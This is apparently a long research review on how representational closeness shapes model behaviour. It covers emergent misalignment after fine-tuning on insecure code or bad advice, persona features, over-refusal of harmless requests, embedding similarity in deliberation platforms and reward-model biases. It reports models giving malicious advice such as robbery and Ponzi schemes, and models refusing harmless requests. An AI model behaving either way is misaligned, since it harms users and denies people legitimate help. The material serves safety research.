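The four views differ on values and on facts that researchers can check. One question of fact is relevant to all four: whether closeness in a model's representations drives its behaviour. If it doesn't, there is little point in correcting the geometry, whoever's notion of similarity is right. A sceptic would expect cosine to predict behaviour only where it happens to match the inner product used in training.

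They also disagree about what closeness in an embedding space reflects. Believers in convergence expect better models to rely less on accidents of wording and more on the structure of the world. Defenders of human judgment and of the people affected have less reason to expect this, and would want to check whether people would treat nearby texts alike.

Whose concepts the space carries depends on what models learn. If they converge on reality, the concepts should be nobody's in particular. But if they mostly absorb the habits of the people who wrote the training text, those missing from the text have reason to object, and an average of human judgments could hide the same imbalance.

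The remaining dispute is whether anyone can inspect a learned similarity well enough to contest it. The view that affected people should have a say depends most on such inspection being possible, since nobody can object to a metric they can't understand. A sceptic would add that every method of inspection involves its own choice of what to compare.

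## Whether closeness in a model's representations decides how safety training generalises

The effects of training can spread too far. A model that learns bad behaviour on a narrow task may start behaving badly more broadly, and a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may start refusing harmless ones. If closeness in a model's representations drives its behaviour, researchers should be able to predict both errors from what lies close to the training data, and reduce them by changing what lies close. The predictions have held up fairly well, but far fewer experiments have tried changing what lies close, and the clearest results from those concern refusals.

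### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, the first known case of emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice about health, law, careers, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

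Researchers usually ask the model open questions, such as "hey I feel bored", and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The results depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. The rates can also shift a lot when a different model judges the same answers, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes, so rates from different studies aren't really comparable.

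Insecure code can't be the whole cause of the broad misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points to a control from the original experiment in which the user said the code was for a security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared, even though the code was nearly the same.

### Features that share directions

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. A feature here is a direction in a model's internal space that stands for something, such as file permissions or swearing. A model represents more features than its internal space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and some overlap, which is called superposition. Strengthening one feature therefore strengthens any other that points partly the same way.

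In symbols, an internal vector h is approximately a sum of features, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code moves h a distance α along the insecure-code direction, so that Δh ≈ αd_insecure. The inner product of h with a feature's direction gives the strength of that feature, so feature j changes by

Δfⱼ = ⟨dⱼ, Δh⟩ ≈ α⟨dⱼ, d_insecure⟩.

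If the directions have length 1 and α is 10, a toxic feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the insecure-code direction gains 2, and a feature perpendicular to it gains nothing.

The derivation makes the simplifying assumptions that features are directions that add up, that the model uses the same direction to write a feature and to read it, and that fine-tuning doesn't change these directions. It also ignores the cutoff that real feature-finding methods apply to weak activations, which might leave a small push with no effect. It takes the push as given and doesn't derive which prompts will receive it.

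To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of features. They selected the 100 features that best distinguished insecure from secure code and the 100 that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They matched features across the two groups by highest cosine similarity and averaged those similarities. In Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, the average was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. The secure-code figure is about what chance would give, since the closest of 100 random directions to any given feature in that model's 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of around 0.05.

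Incorrect health, career and legal advice also fitted the pattern. Features for such advice had similarities of 0.25 to 0.28 to toxic features, and training on it produced 297 to 419 misaligned outputs, compared with 97 for insecure code.

The comparison between models is much less favourable.

| Model | Similarity of insecure code to toxic features | Misaligned outputs after insecure code | Misaligned outputs after secure code |
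|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 11 |

Within the Gemma family, models with lower similarity also produce fewer misaligned outputs, but there are only three of them and they differ in size. Llama-3.1 8B has the highest similarity of the five models tested, yet produces about a third as many misaligned outputs as Gemma-2 2B. Across all five, the linear correlation between similarity and misaligned outputs is 0.03.

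The features come from different sparse autoencoders, so their cosines may not be comparable across families. The size of the push, α, may also differ between models, and nobody measured it. Both points are fair defences of the theory, but they mean that it makes no clear prediction about which family will be more vulnerable.

The last column of the table is harder to explain by closeness. None of these models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning. Training Gemma-2 2B on secure code produced more than half as many misaligned answers as training it on insecure code, although secure-code features are no closer to toxic ones than chance predicts. Something besides closeness must be causing these answers, at least in the smallest model. The security-course control is also hard to explain by closeness, because both versions of the data should strengthen the features for insecure code.

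Minegishi and colleagues also used the similarities to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure examples and removed the half whose representations were closest to toxic features. After training on the rest, Gemma-2 2B gave 57 misaligned outputs, compared with 87 for the full mixture, a reduction of 34.5%. It gave 84 when a random half was removed instead. For the 9B model, the filter reduced the count from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced it to 53.

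The filtered 2B model predicted insecure code about as well as the randomly filtered one did, which suggests that it had still seen plenty and that the filter had not simply removed the insecure code. The advantage over simpler methods is small, though. Filtering by a language model's danger ratings left 59 misaligned outputs, even though the rating model was told to look for things like violence and criminal planning and to ignore code that was merely buggy.

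The filtering result shows that closeness to toxic features helps find the examples that do damage, but not that closeness causes the damage, since those examples may differ in other ways. Minegishi and colleagues similarly call their analysis primarily correlational, because they never changed the distance between two features to see whether misalignment followed.

### Which prompts the training affects

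Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied the part that the derivation leaves open. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured each prompt's cosine distance from the average of the training prompts, using the model as it was before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil each answer was. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

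The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer that gave the best result. For the three datasets of bad advice, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where open-ended prompts weren't noticeably closer.

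Much of this closeness seems to depend on format. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, keeping the content, the model trained on it was much less misaligned on ordinary questions. Such changes of format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This shows a causal effect of format, and it fits the geometric account because the code versions lie further from the test questions. A developer who judged a dataset's danger only by its content would miss this effect.

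Distance from the training data became a poor predictor of how evil the answers were when only the wording of a question changed. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to the end, and the answers became much more or less evil, but the correlation with distance was never stronger than −0.23. A direction that they had fitted to the evilness scores of other prompts predicted evilness better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. A prompt's distance from the training data is therefore only part of what matters, and its direction seems to matter too.

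*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reported lower numbers using a different method. A prompt's activations before fine-tuning explained 22% to 52% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also shifted in more similar directions during training, whereas overlap with random directions predicted almost nothing. The fine-tuned models' scores correlated at about 0.3 with those of the original pretrained model, so some questions seem to be riskier regardless of the training data. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap without changing it, so these results are all correlational.

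### Personas and the number of trained parameters

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the personas a model learns to imitate when it is pretrained on text by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. When the model is then fine-tuned on bad code or bad advice, strengthening a malicious persona lowers the training loss because it makes those outputs more probable. It also makes the persona's other behaviours more probable. This explains the security-course control, since a well-meaning teacher might also write insecure code.

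"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment, so the feature has a causal effect on behaviour. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the usual tests detected any misalignment.

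Nadaf tested whether a persona is needed during training. Nadaf gave a model the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, and used the differences between the model's internal vectors to find a small set of persona directions. These were fixed before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

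This is the best causal evidence on emergent misalignment so far, but it comes from one model with 14 billion parameters. The treated model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. The method matters too. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) pushed a smaller model away from its persona direction during training instead of removing the direction, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%.

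Geometry and personas are compatible explanations. A malicious persona may lie close to bad advice, in which case the closeness that matters depends more on who would say something than on its topic. But there is probably no single persona. Li and colleagues found that the directions for misalignment from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

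Even the high cosines may be inflated by anisotropy. Drake and Eberstadt found that the persona directions from financial and extreme-sports advice had a cosine of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 after they corrected for it. Minegishi and colleagues made no such correction, but their cosine for secure code was at chance level, which suggests that a shared offset isn't responsible for their main result.

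Nadaf's gradient measurements are hard to reconcile with any simple account based on closeness. If training spreads according to the inner product of gradients, insecure code should push a model towards misaligned answers more than harmless data does. At the first training step, insecure code did push slightly harder than the same code with an educational purpose. But the gradient for ordinary harmless chat had a higher cosine similarity to the gradient for misaligned answers (0.023) than the gradient for insecure code did (0.019), so a developer who ranked datasets by this measure would have rated the chat as more dangerous.

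Another explanation concerns how many parameters training can change. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that a low rank provides too few trainable parameters to learn a new skill, so training amplifies an existing persona instead. In Cundy's tests of ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50. However, the rates were only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions.

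Drake and Eberstadt found the highest rate of misaligned answers, 10.4%, at rank 1, and 1.3% at rank 64. Training all the parameters on insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers, but training them all on bad medical advice still produced about 22%. They suggest that both distance and capacity matter. On their account, insecure code is far from broad misalignment, so a model with enough capacity can learn it separately, while bad medical advice is close enough to cause misalignment regardless of capacity. This is a plausible way to combine the accounts, but *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that misalignment instead rose with rank, reaching 17% to 37% when all parameters were trainable.

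*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related argument that general misalignment is easier for training to find than misbehaviour limited to one task, and that it has a lower loss and is more stable. This would explain why training produces general misalignment, but not why the model represents that solution in a way that makes it easy to find.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the opposite error. Lu and colleagues found that during safety fine-tuning, the probability of refusal rose together for toxic prompts and for harmless prompts that only seem toxic, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. The gradients of the two kinds of prompt were already similar in the base model, so the similarity dates from pretraining. Because of this similarity, safety training spread refusals from the toxic prompts to the harmless ones.

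Some of the spread is less specific and extends to ordinary requests, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms. The probability of refusing these requests reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training.

Xue and colleagues varied how close the prompts were to harmful requests in the training data. They first removed only the harmful part of each request, leaving what they call a refusal trigger. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. They then reworded each trigger in three steps, each less similar to the original. By the last step, the example was just a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

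Before safety training, one Llama 3 model refused less than 4% of the triggers. After training on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, it refused 71% of them, and 71%, 64% and 45% in three reworded versions. Because the experiment varied the wording, it shows that wording further from the training text reduces refusals. The last versions are also vaguer than the first, which may account for part of the drop.

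One possible remedy is to train the model to answer harmless requests based on the triggers. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 such examples with training on about 22,000 general instructions, adding the same refusal data to each set. On a benchmark of difficult but harmless requests, the Llama 3 model refused nearly 100% of requests after training with the general instructions and 59% after training with the trigger-based examples. However, the trigger-based training also made it comply with somewhat more harmful requests.

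Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. Mathematics problems hardly resemble requests for help with burglary, so closeness alone can't explain why the model had refused so many of them. It had apparently learned to refuse almost everything, and a few well-chosen counterexamples were enough to correct that.

### Separating the look-alikes

Lu and colleagues changed which prompts the model represents as similar by adding a stage of contrastive training before safety training. Using 250 seemingly toxic prompts and 500 toxic ones, this stage pulled together the middle-layer vectors of prompts from the same group and pushed apart those from different groups, most strongly for the pairs that were hardest to separate. The later layers stayed frozen. Ordinary safety training followed, with the refusals mixed into 20,000 normal examples.

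The similarity of the gradients needs to fall, since it determines how refusals spread, but the contrastive stage acts on vectors. Lu and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the gradient similarity of two prompts can't exceed a weighted inner product of their vectors plus a small error. Lowering this upper bound doesn't guarantee that the gradient similarity will fall, but in their measurements it fell substantially between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts.

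The table first gives the share of OR-Bench requests that each model answered. These 1,319 requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and they were not in the training data. The table then gives the share of each model's responses to harmful requests that were safe.

| Model | Safety training only | Look-alikes added to safety training | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72%, 72% | 69%, 77% | 83%, 81% |
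| Qwen2.5-7B | 34%, 95% | 53%, 95% | 71%, 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59%, 93% | 59%, 91% | 85%, 91% |

The middle column shows the control models, which learned to answer the look-alikes during safety training. This helped much less than first using the look-alikes to separate the two groups, so the improvement doesn't come merely from seeing more harmless examples.

This experiment is closer to a causal test of the geometric account than anything Minegishi and colleagues did, because it reduced the similarity and over-refusal fell. A control run that pushed apart two arbitrary groups of prompts would make it more convincing, since the extra stage may change the model in other useful ways. The extra stage also reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred the resulting model's general responses to those of the model with ordinary safety training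 only 46% of the time.

The contrastive stage also needed people to decide which prompts belonged in which group. Experts had written and checked the 250 look-alikes, and their view of which requests deserve an answer replaced part of the similarity the model had learned from its training text. Different experts might have grouped the prompts differently, and the model would then presumably have refused different requests.

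## Whether embeddings track wording or what people endorse

Safety training can make a model refuse a harmless request because it shares words with a harmful one. Public consultations similarly risk grouping opposing opinions together, because people can disagree in nearly the same words. Consultations need to measure preferential similarity, in which two statements are close if people who endorse one tend to endorse the other. Embedding models mostly learn semantic similarity instead, because their training rewards placing texts close together when they discuss the same topic or answer the same query.

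### Why deliberation platforms embed opinions

On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes the votes as a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells stay empty because a large consultation produces more statements than anyone can read. The organisers still want to group participants with similar views, estimate how people would vote on statements they never saw, and choose a few statements that represent everyone.

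Polis groups participants using only their votes. It fills each empty cell in the table of votes with the average vote on that statement, compresses the table to two dimensions and clusters the participants. Grossi notes that filling in the cells can be objected to on democratic grounds because it attributes views to people who never expressed them.

Text embeddings can also fill the gaps, because every statement has a text before anyone has voted on it. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026), for instance, looks for common ground as a region of an opinion space where nearby points represent similar opinions. This works only if people who endorse one text would also endorse nearby texts. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this assumption in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*.

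### How a reversed opinion can score higher than a paraphrase

The main example starts from an opinion that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" and keeps all the other words. A paraphrase expresses the original opinion in new words, saying that legislation should stay free of religious influence. The embedding model sentence-T5-XL gives the reversal a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original and the paraphrase only 0.82. A platform that relied on these scores would predict that the writer prefers the reversal to the paraphrase, even though the reversal contradicts their view.

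Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting each embedding into two perpendicular parts. The preference part, ψ_S, lies in the few directions that carry stance and values on the topic. The nuisance part, ψ_⊥, covers everything else, including style and wording. The embeddings have length 1, so cosine similarity is just the inner product, and the inner product of a preference part with a nuisance part is always 0. Take a participant's own text a, a statement p that they prefer and a statement n that they like less. The cosine margin, which is the similarity of a to p minus the similarity of a to n, is then

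⟨ψ(a), ψ(p)⟩ − ⟨ψ(a), ψ(n)⟩ = Δ_S + Δ_T,

where

Δ_S = ⟨ψ_S(a), ψ_S(p) − ψ_S(n)⟩ and Δ_T = ⟨ψ_⊥(a), ψ_⊥(p) − ψ_⊥(n)⟩.

Cosine ranks the two statements correctly if the sum is positive. Nobody has measured the two parts for the religion example, but the split below would produce its scores if the reversal had the same nuisance part as the original and exactly the opposite preference part.

| Part of the similarity | Paraphrase | Reversal | Margin |
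|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.065 | −0.065 | 0.13 |
| Nuisance | 0.755 | 0.935 | −0.18 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.05 |

The preference part puts the statements in the right order, but the nuisance part outweighs it.

Blair and colleagues assume that people like a statement less the further its preference part is from their own, and they measure the loss by the squared distance. Expanding the squares gives a true margin of 2Δ_S + ‖ψ_S(n)‖² − ‖ψ_S(p)‖². Cosine omits the last two terms, which compare the lengths of the two preference parts, and adds Δ_T, which has nothing to do with what the person wants.

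The problem is hard to see in ordinary data because people who share a stance often use the same words. In a debate on abortion, one side tends to write about choice and the other about life, so Δ_S and Δ_T usually point the same way. When Blair and colleagues sorted statements into five bands by their similarity to a participant's own text, approval was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the closest band than in the furthest, for all four models they tried. Shared wording alone could produce this gap, so it does not establish that embeddings capture preferences.

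According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), embeddings place a sentence close to its negation because models learn from context, and "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in similar contexts. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found the same problem in two models that place sounds and text in one space. In both, a query with a negation was at least as close to its affirmative opposite as to a paraphrase.

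### Setting wording against stance

The main tests used 11 datasets from Polis, Remesh and a set of research surveys, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. The topics included abortion, campus protests, Brexit and Seattle's minimum wage. Each test case, or natural triplet, consisted of a participant's own text, a statement the participant had rated higher and one they had rated lower. A model was right if the higher-rated statement had the higher cosine similarity to the participant's text, so guessing would score 50%. About 93% of the 1.46 million triplets came from one Polis conversation in Bowling Green. Blair and colleagues therefore averaged the scores across datasets, which gives a conversation with 11 participants as much weight as one with 298.

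They also built 875 hard triplets in which wording and stance conflict. GPT-4o rewrote participants' texts twice, once keeping the opinion but changing the words, and once keeping most of the words but reversing the opinion. The table shows the accuracy of four models on both kinds of triplet, before and after retraining.

| Model | Natural, before | Hard, before | Natural, after | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
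| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

Before retraining, BGE-large scored 59.2% on natural triplets but only 6.3% on hard ones, where it rated the reversal as more similar than the paraphrase almost every time. Blair and colleagues take such drops to suggest that cosine similarity's apparent success at tracking preferences on natural data comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. The test supports only a narrower conclusion, that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict about as strongly as GPT-4o could make them. In the split above, the nuisance part outweighed the preference part even though the preference part was working properly.

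Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the effect of shared wording from that of agreement, using 80 pairs of short texts. Half the pairs agreed and half conflicted, and each half included pairs that shared most of their words and pairs that shared few. Nine encoder setups were each tested on two tasks, giving 18 results. When Frias compared reworded agreements with lightly edited reversals, as the hard triplets do, every reversal scored above every agreement in 13 of the 18. But when both kinds of pair shared most of their words, the two best encoders, one of them a BGE model, scored the agreeing pair higher 79% to 90% of the time. Some other encoders stayed near chance. The study is small, with ten pairs of each type, and only one person labelled them. Still, it suggests that some encoders detect a reversal but give it too little weight.

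### Retraining on hard triplets

Blair and colleagues then trained on hard triplets, and they prove a theorem about why this should help. It covers a scorer that multiplies the nuisance part by a factor λ, so that its margin is Δ_S + λΔ_T. Ordinary cosine has λ = 1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the Bradley–Terry loss that developers use for reward models. If Δ_T averages zero or less among triplets with the same preference part Δ_S, and less than zero for some values of Δ_S, then any λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 has a lower expected loss than λ = 1. Hard triplets are meant to satisfy this condition.

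The proof uses the slope of the loss with respect to λ, which for one triplet is −Δ_T/(1 + e^margin). At λ = 0 the margin is Δ_S, so the denominator is the same for every triplet in a group. Because Δ_T averages below zero, the expected slope there is positive. The loss is convex in λ, so its slope never decreases as λ increases, and the loss rises throughout the range from λ = 0 to λ = 1. In the example about religion, the loss is 0.63 at λ = 0, 0.67 at λ = 0.5 and 0.72 at λ = 1.

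It also keeps falling as λ drops below 0, reaching 0.55 at λ = −1. The scorer would then count shared wording against a statement, which is a new mistake, so Blair and colleagues stop the training early. The theorem also doesn't cover natural data, where wording often helps and ignoring it could make predictions worse.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote opinions on political and social issues for the training set, and GPT-4o turned them into hard triplets, in which wording and stance conflict. Training sentence-T5-XL on 750 of these raised its accuracy on hard triplets from 48.3% to 80.0%, but on natural triplets only from 65.2% to 68.6%. The natural figure matters more for a real consultation, where strong conflicts between wording and stance are rare. Predictions became more accurate for 52% of the participants and less accurate for 31%. Some of the gain on natural triplets doesn't depend on the conflict,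 because training on triplets in which wording and stance went together also raised natural accuracy, to 67.0%.

GPT-4o wrote the test triplets with the same instructions as the training triplets, so the 80% accuracy may partly measure how well the model learned GPT-4o's way of paraphrasing. Accuracy was still 80.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training triplets instead, which makes that explanation less likely. But GPT-4o still wrote the test, and in both cases a language model determined what counted as the opposite of a participant's opinion, without the participant's input.

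Many errors on natural data remained after retraining. Blair and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 913 of them by cause. It attributed 61% to surface similarity and another 20% to participants writing too little to reveal a view, which no embedding model can fix.

### A similarity learned from votes

Where participants have voted, a platform can learn preferential similarity from them directly. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL as it was and, for each dataset, fitted a table of weights L that turns an embedding into 20 numbers. The predicted utility of statement x for the writer of text a is

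U = −‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖²,

a weighted distance of the same form as the fairness metrics that researchers learn from people's judgments. Training chose L so that statements people preferred ended up closer to their own texts.

This projection reached 77.6% on natural triplets from participants whose votes it had not seen, and 81.1% on the hard triplets without training on them. The hard test therefore can't be measuring only GPT-4o's habits. In the example about religion, the paraphrase now has a similarity of 0.99 and the reversal −0.74. About 50 labelled triplets on a topic were enough to match the retrained model.

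Because the base model didn't change, the projection could only select and reweight information already in the model's embeddings. That apparently included information about preferences, but cosine similarity made poor use of it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches a parallel conclusion about models that compare images with text. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of the embedding's length. The text embedding therefore does record the negation, and the failure comes when the model turns embeddings into a similarity score.

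The projection comes closer than anything else in this section to letting the people affected define similarity, but that requires separate votes for every topic. The fit also minimises the average error, so a distinction that matters only to a few participants probably has little influence on L. Using votes doesn't completely remove the influence of wording either. Fitting the projection to the retrained model instead of the original raised accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4% and left natural accuracy about the same, at 78.0%. Blair and colleagues suspect that a projection fitted to natural data keeps some directions that merely correlate with preferences.

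They also write that such an embedding can help people make sense of a debate and surface diverse views, but that nobody should treat it as a perfect record of what a person thinks or base binding decisions on it.

### Quantities

Policy opinions often depend on numbers. Someone who wants wind turbines at least 2 kilometers from any home would also endorse a limit of 2000 meters, but would find a limit of 2 meters absurd. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, argue that a model meant to capture semantic similarity should place "2 kilometers" clearly closer to "2000 meters" than to "2 meters". They don't report a score for that exact case, but their tests of 24 embedding models suggest that models can't be relied on to meet this standard.

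In one test, embedding models had to place a phrase such as "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models got 68% of such comparisons right on average, and the best got 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the most downloaded models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because of the shared ".5". Larger and newer models were not clearly better.

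In a second test, Opitz and Michail took 100 random numbers and measured how far apart each pair was in value and in spelling. Spelling distance is the number of characters (or tokens) one must add, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. For example, "15" and "150" are one character apart, while "99" and "100" are three apart. In 19 of the 24 models, embedding similarity followed spelling more closely than value.

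Reweighting the embedding had recovered a good deal of hidden information about preferences, but it barely helped with quantities. A regression that weighted each dimension separately raised the average rank correlation with physical distance only from 0.33 to 0.36. Better weights for existing embeddings may therefore not be enough, and models may need training that rewards them for getting quantities right. These results concern bare numbers and phrases, and a full sentence about wind turbines might give a model more context.

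### What a wrong similarity does to a minority

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) gives a rule for choosing a slate of statements to represent a population. If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and all its members like some statement to a certain degree, then at least one member must get a statement they like that much. With 100 participants and five statements, a group of 20 is large enough to deserve one.

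Suppose 20 of the 100 oppose a congestion charge but discuss traffic and clean air in the same terms as its supporters. If an embedding places 12 of them among the supporters, the other 8 are too few to claim a statement, and a summary of the larger cluster describes 12 opponents as supporters. If the 20 instead make the same objection in three different vocabularies, the embedding may split them into clusters of 7, 7 and 6, each too small to claim a statement.

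A check that relies on the same similarity measure could miss this. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audits deliberations in which participants propose questions for a panel of experts and a moderator or an algorithm selects a few. Blair and colleagues report that the audit uses the cosine similarity of question embeddings to estimate how much a participant values a selected question. If opposing concerns score as similar, the audit will count people as represented by a question from the other side. However, closeness in topic is a better guide to interest in a question than to agreement with a position, since both sides may want to know the same thing, such as whether a congestion charge reduces traffic.

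The deliberation platform BCause places arguments on a map according to their sentence embeddings. De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, say that this keeps minority positions visible. That should hold for a minority position expressed in unusual terms, but one expressed in the majority's vocabulary could end up inside the majority's cluster.

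People who write unusual texts and people who feel outnumbered seem to be largely different groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI has changed their lives, and whether their opinion differed from most people's. It also picked out the texts whose embeddings were furthest from their neighbours. Of the people who either wrote one of these texts or said their opinion differed, fewer than 10% did both. (Two unrelated groups, each a tenth of the participants, would overlap by about 5% on this measure.) One outlier argued that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but people who make such unusual arguments typically didn't see themselves as a minority. The overlap is low partly because, for tariffs, the method looked for unusual texts among people with the same stance. A model trained on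 human ratings scored how well AI-written summaries represented each participant, and both groups scored 0.02 to 0.08 lower than everyone else on a scale from 0 to 1.

Better embeddings have so far improved grouping only a little. Blair and colleagues clustered Remesh participants by the embeddings of their comments and checked whether they agreed more with comments from their own cluster than with others. Approval was 5.6 percentage points higher within clusters with the original model, 6.7 points higher with the retrained model, and 6.6 points higher with the projection learned from votes, though the projection's gain over the original could easily be due to chance. Clustering can also fail a minority, however good the similarity measure is. Grossi points out that the standard method minimises the total distance between people and the centres of their groups, which can leave some individuals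 in a group whose centre is far from their views.

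## What reward models take from their base model and from surface features

A reward model starts out as a language model, with the associations it learned from its training text. Training on human preference data is supposed to overwrite those associations wherever people judge differently. Benchmark scores are a poor way to check whether this happens, because two reward models can rank most pairs of responses the same way and still reward quite different things.

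### Scoring every word as an answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. This method, exhaustive token search, finds each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

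One question provides little evidence, so Christian and colleagues followed up in 2026 with 54 questions and ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small variations in wording, such as "of all time" instead of "ever". The models scored words from two lists that psychologists had validated. The first list covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). The second covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

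When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

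Llama-based reward models favor agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten top-scoring tokens in both groups, with averages of 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama-based models and 5 to 0 for Gemma-based models.

The second list gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing in the world, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed, while the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. If a model ranks authority words high for both questions, the ranking probably just reflects how plausible the words are as answers.

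### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models. They took 82 nouns that are single tokens in both models' vocabularies and compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so it predates any preference training.

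They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward in its own right. As with implicit reward models, the change in a token's log probability from one model to the other can serve as its score. Tokens that neither model would ever write can have huge changes, however, so the researchers weighted each change by the token's average probability:

½(p + q)(ln q − ln p),

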